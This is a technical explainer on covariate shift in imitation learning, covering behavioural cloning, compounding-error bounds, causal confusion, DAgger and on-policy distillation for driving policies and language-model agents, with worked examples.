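# Covariate shift and data selection when a policy generates its own training data

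## Imitation learning, covariate shift and self-generated data

Imitation learning trains a machine on examples of someone else doing the task. Engineers use it for self-driving cars, robot arms and language models, mostly because demonstrating a behaviour is easier than writing down a rule or a numerical reward for it. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the machine's actions affect its later inputs. An image classifier has no influence on which photograph arrives next, but a slight steering error changes what a car's camera records a moment later, and the car may end up in a place that no demonstration covered. Statisticians use the term covariate shift when the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training while the right answer for any given input stays the same. An obvious solution is to train the machine on situations it got itself into, but unless someone else supplies the right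 actions there, it is learning from its own actions.

### A car and a software bug

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here usually a neural network. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, where the state is everything the policy conditions on when it acts. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. The expert is the person or stronger model whose actions the policy should reproduce.

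Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, for example, uses a small network to drive a simulated car. The state is the last quarter-second of camera images and lidar (laser range) readings, plus the car's motion and a string of points marking the lane ahead. The action sets the throttle, brake and steering. The policy picks a new action 20 times a second, or 1,200 times a minute. The expert is the simulator's autopilot, which has direct access to the simulated world and needs no camera. Kieto recorded 448 of its drives, typically 30 seconds long, and each drive is one trajectory.

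The same vocabulary fits a language model that repairs software. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a bug in a codebase, write a patch and submit it. The model can read files, run tests and execute commands, and one attempt may take up to 80 turns. Each token the model writes, which is a word or piece of a word, is an action. Besides the codebase, the state includes the problem description, every earlier command and its output, and the model's own written reasoning, because all of these are input for the next token. A wrong guess about which file holds the bug therefore stays in the state for the rest of the attempt, even if the model has not changed any code. In the larger of their two set-ups, the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the student, meaning the model in training, was a 32-billion-parameter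 version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. An expert model that supplies probabilities for each possible token, and not just finished text, is usually called a teacher.

Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to learn from such recordings: supervised training to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. With $M$ recorded pairs of state $s_j$ and action $a_j$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, the standard loss, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives step by step, is

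$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the training usually penalises the distance between the predicted action and the expert's. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is the same procedure. Lauffer and colleagues exclude the development environment's output from the loss, so the student is trained to write the expert's commands but not to predict the resulting test logs.

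That formula does not include the states the policy will reach when it is in control. Kieto's network had an average steering error of about 0.013, on a scale from −1 to 1, on held-out moments from the autopilot's own drives. As Kieto points out, this does not establish that the network can drive. Only running it could show that, and it did drive for hours on otherwise empty roads without a collision, although this was Kieto's own observation and not a controlled benchmark. A mismatch between training and use is therefore a reason to look closely, but it does not prove that the policy will fail.

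### What shifts and what stays the same

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how Pomerleau encountered the mismatch around 1990 with a converted Chevy van. A network learned to steer the van from about five minutes of a person's driving. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show the view from near the edge or how to steer back, although a network driving by itself would sometimes drift there. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres or 6 degrees out of line. A simple steering model supplied the corrected direction for each view.

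The trick depends on a fact about the task: there is a right way to steer from the edge of the road whether or not anyone has recorded it. The formal definition of covariate shift rests on the same fact. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the correct output. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the condition, which goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), as

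$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x).$$

In imitation learning, $x$ is the state and $y$ is the expert's action. The inequality means that the van is near the edge more often when the policy drives than in the recordings. The equality means that the expert would steer the same way from there, whether the expert or the policy had let the van drift.

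*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies Shimodaira's term to this gap between the expert's states and the learner's. The term fits well but not perfectly, because $p_{\text{use}}(x)$ is fixed in the textbook problem, whereas in imitation it depends on the policy and so changes with every round of training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_{\pi^*}$ for the average distribution of states under the expert $\pi^*$ and $d_\pi$ for the one under the learner $\pi$. Behavioural cloning minimises the loss over $d_{\pi^*}$, but performance depends on the loss over $d_\pi$. Engineers can generally sample from $d_\pi$ only by letting the learner act. In the worst case, the resulting mistakes grow with the square of the trajectory's length.

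Covariate shift can also occur without this feedback loop. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved erratically in the other, because it had learned to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The change of direction caused this shift, not the network's own errors. Uneven data collection can have a similar effect. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) deliberately distorts sets of expert demonstrations in its experiments. One version changes the balance between states near to and far from a representative point, to mimic collectors who avoid costly situations, and another samples the time steps of each trajectory unevenly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the more exact term "policy-induced distribution shift"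 for a mismatch that the learner itself causes.

A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is a different problem from covariate shift, because reweighting the old recordings cannot fix it. If the van is driven in a country where traffic keeps to the other side, the same camera image may call for different steering, and the old recordings then contain the wrong answer. Kimura and Hino also define target shift, which swaps the roles of $x$ and $y$ in covariate shift, so that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ does not. This happens when a new route has more left turns but the scenes that go with a left turn look the same as before.

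The equality can fail when the state leaves out information that affects the expert's action. In Kieto's data, the points marking the lane always follow the first branch at a junction, while the autopilot may take another. Near a junction, almost the same input can therefore be paired with a left turn in one recording and driving straight on in another. Collecting more left turns changes $p(y \mid x)$ at that junction, even though the autopilot itself has not changed.

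Many writers use "covariate shift" more loosely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mismatch between training data and deployment data, with no condition on the labels. Santana counts imperfect demonstrations among its causes, such as a human overshooting a turn, but under the formal definition an overshoot is a bad label. The strict sense is worth keeping because methods that correct how often inputs appear do not fix wrong labels.

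### Whose states and whose actions

The literature often discusses two different training set-ups under the heading of covariate shift. One is imitation of an expert, where the policy trains on states the expert reached and then runs in states it reaches itself. The other is training on self-generated data, where the policy produced both the states and the actions that serve as labels. A verifier, such as a test suite, a person, a model that scores answers, or a majority vote, usually accepts or rejects the generated samples before the policy trains on them.

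| Set-up | Where the inputs come from | Where the labels come from | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an expert | States the expert reached | The expert's actions | States that matter in use are rare or absent |
| Training on self-generated data | States the policy reached | The policy's own actions, often after a verifier | The labels: an error that passes the verifier becomes a target |

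Lauffer and colleagues have evidence on both rows of the table. For the gap in the inputs, they took students that had already trained on Claude's trajectories and ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten problems. They converted the full history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. Imitation had not closed the gap. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept growing after that.

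Lauffer and colleagues tested whether a student's own turns should count as labels, using trajectories in which the student starts and the expert takes over at a random turn. The student's early turns remain in the state, so the expert responds to situations the student actually creates. All the trajectories ended in a patch that passed the tests. With only the expert's turns in the loss, the 32-billion-parameter student went from solving 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, to 40.0%. With the student's turns also in the loss, it reached 31.8%. The choice made no difference for a 7-billion-parameter student, but the larger student's results show that a student's states can be useful training inputs even when its actions are poor labels.

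The states and the actions can therefore come from different sources. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, uses the combination missing from the table, the learner's states with the expert's actions. Some driving research also mixes model and human data. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes RoaD, a method for traffic simulators that samples many continuations from the model, keeps those closest to what the real vehicles did, and treats them as demonstrations. The actions are the model's own, and the human record is used only as a filter. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lets the model drift without guidance, then trains it to predict the logged future from wherever it ended up. These labels come from the human record, but the driver was in a slightly different position, so they only approximate what the driver would have done after drifting.

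Data is called on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from any other source, including an older version of the same policy. Training a policy on its own samples changes the policy, so data it generated before the update becomes off-policy.

The equality in the definition of covariate shift is no longer guaranteed in self-generated data, because the recorded action is the policy's and the expert might have chosen a different one.

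### Density ratio, support, entropy and divergence

A handful of quantities recur wherever people try to measure or correct these mismatches. The density ratio compares how common an item is in two distributions:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

A ratio of 10 means the item is ten times as common in use as in the training data. When the ratio, exact or estimated, multiplies an example's loss, it is called an importance weight.

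The support of a distribution is the set of items to which it gives non-zero probability:

$$\operatorname{supp}(p) = \{x : p(x) > 0\}.$$

An item outside the support of the training distribution never appears in the data, however much of it one collects.

Entropy describes how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Token entropy is the entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities at one position. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.06.

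The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{train}} \,\|\, p_{\text{use}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{use}}(x)}.$$

This is large when items that are common in training are rare in use. The other direction is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{use}} \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}) = \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

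which is large when items that are common in use were rare in training.

Suppose a car is either centred in its lane or drifting, and that the expert drifts 1% of the time and the policy 10%. The density ratio is 10 for drifting and about 0.91 for being centred. The divergence from training to use is 0.07. The divergence from use to training is 0.14, because it gives more weight to drifting states, which are rare in the demonstrations. If the expert never drifted, drifting would lie outside the support of the training data. The ratio would then require division by zero, and the divergence from use to training would be infinite, while the divergence from training to use would be only 0.11.

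The same formulas can compare two models' next-token probabilities in a given state. Often one of the two is a reference model, a fixed model such as the starting checkpoint or a teacher that serves as a comparison for the policy or its data. In the recorded states, behavioural cloning lowers the KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the policy's.

A practitioner who finds a mismatch can change the source of the data, weight the existing data, or discard part of it. Training only on the samples, or parts of samples, that pass some criterion is called selective imitation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a version of each approach: asking the expert for more demonstrations where the policy has low confidence, multiplying the loss by a measure of how good each action was, and keeping only the trajectories with the highest total reward. Only a new source can add states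 missing from the existing data. Discarding data also shifts the input distribution. Kieto collected drives with quotas for left turns, right turns and going straight, but 89% of the five-frame windows that entered the loss were straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving a junction. Kieto then dropped windows with no clear majority direction to keep the error statistics for each direction clean, which removed some of the moments when a turn begins.

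## Judging whether small errors will compound

A driving policy that agrees with its expert on 99 steps out of 100 may drive almost as well as the expert, or it may leave the road on most runs. The outcome depends mainly on what happens after a mistake, and researchers disagree about how common the second outcome is.

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a trajectory. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under the policy $\pi$, so it is at most $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the steps. It means little unless we know whether the expert or the learned policy generated the states in that average.

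### Two error rates

Engineers usually measure $\varepsilon$ on held-out demonstrations, so the states are the expert's. The chance that the policy disagrees with the expert somewhere along an expert trajectory is then at most $T\varepsilon$. After a disagreement the policy may reach states that the measurement did not cover, and there it might pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives the bound that Ross and colleagues state for behavioural cloning:

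$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)] = \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree.

This is a ceiling, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the previous item is always correct, and in use it is the learner's own output. The expected number of mistakes is

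$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

The same formula describes a yes-or-no signal that the learner copies forward and accidentally flips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. After a flip, every later copy is wrong until another flip restores it. With $T=80$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner makes about 20 mistakes on average, compared with 0.8 for 80 independent predictions with the same error rate.

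The bound improves if $\varepsilon$ describes the learner's own states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)] = \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues let the learner act for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest, then compare this with a handover one step earlier. The two runs differ only in who acts at step $t$. Their costs are equal if the learner and expert agree there, and otherwise differ by at most $u$. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives $uT\varepsilon$. The error rate $\varepsilon$ has to hold on the learner's states because the learner chose every action before step $t$.

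If the expert can steer back to the lane within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1. But if one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which eliminates the improvement.

A policy may disagree with the expert much more often on the states it reaches by itself than on the demonstrations, for example on 20% of states rather than 1%. DAgger collects expert labels on the states the policy reaches, so training can reduce the higher error rate directly, though not necessarily to 1%.

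*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates both theorems with $\varepsilon$ measured on the learner's states. This is a slip for the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which Ross and colleagues state with $\varepsilon$ measured on the expert's states. The misprinted version is true but useless, because a single mistake can add at most $T$ to the total cost, so the $uT\varepsilon$ bound is always at least as tight. The extra factor in the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound arises because the error is measured on demonstrations, but the policy will run on different states.

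### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and whether the expert's data covers the states the learner will reach.

In the "easy" regime, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Enough data then drives $\varepsilon$, and therefore $T^2\varepsilon$, towards zero. The remedy is more demonstrations and a sufficiently flexible network.

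In the "hard" regime, some error is unavoidable because no setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the expert, perhaps because its network is too small or it lacks a sensor that the expert has. The learner also reaches states that the expert never visits, so the density ratio is unbounded and the recordings contain no example of how to recover. Spencer and colleagues conclude that only further access to the expert can avoid the $T^2\varepsilon$ worst case.

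The "Goldilocks" regime lies between them. The learner still cannot represent the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner will visit often enough that

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)} \le C.$$

The error rate on the learner's states is then at most $C\varepsilon$, so the $uT\varepsilon$ bound becomes $TCu\varepsilon$. The older $T^2\varepsilon$ bound still applies, so the extra cost is at most the smaller of the two.

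Take a run of 80 steps and an error rate of 0.01:

| States on which $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Further condition | Bound | Most it can add to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's | $u=1$ | $uT\varepsilon$ | 0.8 |
| The expert's | $u=1$, $C=5$ | $TCu\varepsilon$ | 4 |
| The expert's | None | $T^2\varepsilon$ | 64 |

An extra cost of 4 out of a possible 80 may be tolerable, but 64 is close to total failure. The density ratio helps only while $Cu$ is below $T$, so here $C$ must be below 80. At this error rate, the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is uninformative for runs of more than 100 steps because it exceeds the highest possible cost of a run.

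$C$ is hard to know in advance because it is the largest ratio over all states, and a single state that the recordings rarely cover can make it very large. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime, where reweighting old recordings could work, is common in real applications. They propose a family of algorithms called ALICE that does this reweighting with the help of a simulator.

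Their experiments mostly show that the standard benchmarks are easy. With 25 expert trajectories, behavioural cloning matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The largest shortfall was on the four-legged Ant, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186 and results varied widely between runs. Good results on these tasks therefore don't establish that a method can cope with compounding errors.

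### A car that keeps braking

Suppose a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every five seconds, and a policy chooses an action 20 times a second. Repeating the previous action is then correct on 99 steps out of 100, so a network that receives the previous action as input could reach an error rate of 0.01 on the driver's recordings without using any information about the road. If it then drives this way, the previous action is its own instead of the driver's, so once it brakes it never stops braking.

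Spencer and colleagues call this the latching effect. It can occur even when the previous action isn't an input to the network, because the car's speed or a few earlier camera frames can reveal that action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the version that arises from observation histories as a widespread special case of causal confusion.

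The term "causal confusion" comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, the camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. Covering the dashboard would make it drive better.

In one set of experiments, some policies received an extra input showing the previous action. In the Atari games, this was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out expert data. But those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others when in control, and some never did. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action had a lower held-out loss but also a lower score.

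De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's past positions had a lower held-out perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989). But it drove only 54% as far and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

De Haan and colleagues attribute such failures to confounding. The previous state and action influence both what the policy sees now and what the expert does now, which creates correlations that no longer hold when the policy takes over. Spencer and colleagues reply that this is ordinary covariate shift. They argue that the recordings include the previous state and action, so neither is hidden, and that behavioural cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. They blame limited data or a limited model. They repeated some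 earlier experiments, including de Haan and colleagues', with stronger optimisation and different model classes, and report reasonable results from behavioural cloning. They agree that if a cause were missing from the recordings altogether, more recordings could not repair the damage.

Spencer and colleagues have the better argument about the definition, and it fits the cases where more demonstrations closed the gap. But their condition about covering every combination is hard to meet. If the dashboard light comes on every time the driver brakes and at no other time, no amount of ordinary driving will separate the two. An engineer can hide the suspect input or ask the expert what to do in states where the correlation fails, and both remedies work whatever the problem is called.

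### When longer runs are no harder

The $T^2\varepsilon$ argument starts from a given error rate and doesn't account for how the errors are spread over trajectories. Consider two policies with $T=80$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, each making an average of 0.8 mistakes per expert trajectory. One is wrong at every step of 1% of trajectories and makes no mistakes on the rest, so its extra cost is at most $0.01\times 80=0.8$. The other makes a single mistake in 80% of trajectories. If each mistake is unrecoverable and happens at the start, the extra cost is $0.8\times 80=64$.

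The chance of at least one disagreement in a trajectory is therefore more informative than the error rate per step. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, this chance is also the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. An estimate from expert trajectories then applies to the learner's own runs without a density ratio.

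Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, build on this. Minimising log loss, the standard loss for behavioural cloning, also maximises the probability of whole trajectories. They prove that, with enough data, this brings the learner's distribution over trajectories close to the expert's. If $V$ is the expected total reward of a run and $R$ is the most a run can earn, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

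$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $n$ is the number of expert trajectories and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, one of which must be the expert. The trajectory length $T$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the loss of reward is at most 0.14, whether a run has 50 steps or 500. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

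The policy must also share its parameters across steps, as nearly all neural networks do. With a separate network for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. Under parameter sharing, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth for every set of policies, even if it can query the expert interactively and $u=1$. They construct problems where such queries help for other reasons, for example when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but easy to correct on the next step.

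Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps and rewards scaled so that the expert averaged 1. As runs got longer, the learner's shortfall hardly changed on Walker2d and shrank slightly on BeamRider, perhaps because longer runs supply more training examples. It grew slightly for a car avoiding obstacles and clearly for a small language model that had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to the expert becoming more complex as the sequences lengthen. In all four tasks the learner had the same architecture as the expert, which puts them in the easy regime by design.

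The results are weaker for stochastic experts, which may choose different actions in the same state, as a language model does when it samples text. With $n$ trajectories, the main error term shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. If the maximum total reward is fixed, the length of the run, $T$, still doesn't matter. If every step can earn up to 1, the number of trajectories needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that querying the expert interactively cannot avoid this in the worst case. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a constant.

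Continuous actions add a further difficulty, because a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore close to 1 even for an excellent driver. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that Foster and colleagues' setting is ill-suited to continuous control for a related reason. It cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth of errors in continuous control. The proof concerns the worst case, which Walker2d, a task with continuous actions, shows is not typical.

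### When no available policy matches the expert

In practice the learner often cannot represent the expert, for instance when a small model imitates a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that log loss can then amplify errors even with unlimited data. They compare distributions over trajectories using the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. In some problems the best available policy is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, while the policy with the lowest log loss is at a distance of order $T\varepsilon^2$.

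The policy with the lower log loss can be the worse one. For example, policy A copies a deterministic expert perfectly except in one trajectory in 1,000, where it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.01 at all 80 steps. Its average loss per trajectory is $0.001\times 80\times\ln 100\approx 0.37$. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.996 at every step, for a loss of 0.32. Selecting by log loss would therefore pick B, even though it departs from the expert in 27% of trajectories, compared with 0.1% for A.

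Rohatgi and colleagues show that the amplification is at most roughly proportional to $T$ if no policy gives an extremely low probability to an action the expert might take. Mixing some of the expert's probabilities into the loss removes that condition, but requires access to those probabilities. They also prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step has an amplification factor proportional to $T$ on some problem. This proof uses policies with no shared parameters and a best available distance of $2^{-T}$, so it establishes a limit in principle but does not indicate how much damage to expect.

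The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. The $\rho$-estimator compares policies on whole trajectories and limits how much any one trajectory can count, which keeps the amplification constant however long the run. It is impractical for large models because it has to search over pairs of policies. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, if a standard cryptographic problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can come close to constant amplification in general, even for a simple class of linear models. Smaller improvements remain possible, and it is partly open whether interactive access to the expert could overcome the limit.

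Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, provide the experimental counterpart to the Walker2d result. Their experts saw the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid, while the learners saw only the last three observations and so could not fully represent the experts. Over runs of 50 to 450 steps, behavioural cloning's shortfall grew strongly with run length, even after they scaled the rewards to a fixed range, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues found little growth on similar tasks when the learner could match its expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that compounding comes mainly from the mismatch between learner and expert, more than from a shortage of data.

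Human demonstrators may also be hard to represent. Many robots execute a chunk of several actions before using a new observation, which is often thought to help because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Policies that made a new decision at every step, but from an old observation, matched or beat the chunked ones, so making fewer decisions did not explain the benefit. The researchers also found that a person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. A policy that sees only the current observation may be unable to reproduce such behaviour, however many demonstrations it trains on.

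### Testing a trained policy

A direct test is to run the policy, have the expert label the states it reaches, and compare the error rate on those states with the rate on held-out demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues propose the error on the policy's own states as a standard measure for imitation benchmarks. If both rates are low and the policy still fails at the task, the cause may be a few very serious mistakes, or an expert who is not good enough. If only the rate on the policy's own states is high, the policy is making its mistakes in states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

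Held-out error alone can mislead. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes low error on recordings but poor performance in control as the mark of a causally confused policy. Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss tracked reward well during one Walker2d training run, but when they trained with squared error, policies with almost the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards. For discrete actions, a useful baseline is the error of a rule that repeats the previous action. A policy that barely beats this baseline may be latching, and retraining it with the history hidden will help show whether it is.

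The next step is to plot the error at each time step, with one curve for the expert's trajectories and one for the policy's runs. If both curves rise together, the later part of the task is probably harder. A widening gap suggests compounding. If the policy's error rate grows by the same amount at each step, its total number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. Runs that crash should stay in the average as failures, because dropping them leaves only the successful runs at later steps and makes the curve look too flat. If the expert can't label the states, an engineer can plot task failures by step, or measure how far the policy's states have moved from the expert's, as Lauffer and colleagues did.

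A classifier can find differences between the states in the demonstrations and those in the policy's runs without any expert labels. It is trained on equal numbers of states from each source and tested on trajectories held out from training. The data is split by trajectory because neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical and would otherwise appear in both the training and test sets. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier can barely distinguish the two sources.

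Even when a classifier does barely better than chance at telling the policy's states from the expert's, the difference between them may be important. In the earlier example, where the expert drifts 1% of the time and the policy 10%, the best possible classifier is right only 54.5% of the time. Its scores for individual states are more informative, since a well-calibrated classifier would give a drifting state a 91% chance of coming from the policy. High accuracy doesn't prove there is a problem either, because the classifier may be relying on a timestamp or a harmless habit of driving slightly to the left. The states to worry about are those that the classifier confidently assigns to the policy and where the policy also makes serious mistakes.

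Changing the training data gives stronger evidence about the cause. If more demonstrations or a larger network close the gap, the problem was in the easy regime. If they don't, one can add expert labels for states the policy visits and see whether performance recovers. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) does this with HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger with a human expert, to test whether long action sequences help robots mainly by reducing compounding errors.

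## Choosing who generates the training data

When a policy makes its worst mistakes in states that the demonstrations barely cover, an engineer has to decide who should act during the next round of data collection and who should supply the right actions. Four sources are common:

| Source | Who reaches the states | What the policy learns from | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | The expert | The expert's actions | Recordings | Expert runs |
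| DAgger | The policy, at first with the expert's help | The expert's actions | An expert who can respond in any state | New expert labels in every round |
| On-policy distillation | The policy | A teacher's probabilities for the policy's own tokens | Access to those probabilities | Fresh samples, each with a pass through the teacher |
| The policy's own successes | The policy | Its own actions | A verifier, and a policy that sometimes succeeds | Failed attempts |

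Expert trajectories are the simplest option. One set can train any number of students, and the expert doesn't have to be available during training. But further gains require increasing amounts of data. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that training on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The company estimates that reaching 70% the same way would take about 2 million prompts.

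### Expert labels on the policy's states

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, asks the expert what to do in states that the policy reaches. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, write the policy that acts in round $i$ as

$$\mu_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\pi_i.$$

At each step the expert $\pi^*$ acts with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the current policy $\pi_i$ does. The whole procedure is:

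1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the mixture $\mu_i$ act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for an action in each of those states, including the ones where the policy was in control.
4. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train the next policy on the combined data, move $\beta_i$ towards zero and return to step 2.

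Suppose the expert's recordings contain 1,000 states and the car is drifting in 10 of them. The first policy drifts 10% of the time, so 1,000 states from its own driving add 100 drifting states, each labeled with the expert's correction. Drifting now makes up 110 of 2,000 states, or 5.5% of the data instead of 1%. If the retrained policy drifts only 4% of the time, another 1,000 states bring the total to 150 drifting states out of 3,000, or 5%. Training still includes the old data, so the policy doesn't lose what it learned about states it no longer visits.

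Ross and colleagues prove that if some policy can fit the combined data well, then after enough rounds at least one policy in the sequence has a low error rate on its own states. The method requires an expert who is available to label new states in each round. A model can label thousands of states overnight, but a human driver has to choose a steering angle for frame after frame of the policy's driving.

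### A teacher that scores the student's tokens

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer, and the teacher only computes how probable each of the student's tokens was, given everything before it.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, proposed a general form of distillation in which a setting controls how much of the training text comes from the student. In one test the teacher and student had the same architecture and size, but only the teacher had trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before distillation, the teacher scored 20.5% and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the students scored higher than the teacher, and training entirely on the student's own text worked best.

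The usual loss today is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher $\pi_T$, averaged over states that the student reaches:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

Reverse KL divergence penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Behavioural cloning uses forward KL, which penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher considers likely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the choice of divergence is separate from the choice of whose states to train on.

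According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations don't compute the full divergence. They score only the token the student actually chose:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is +0.41 and the token becomes more likely. Comparing the two models on the student's few most probable tokens gives more information per state than scoring only the token it chose, and takes less compute than comparing the whole vocabulary.

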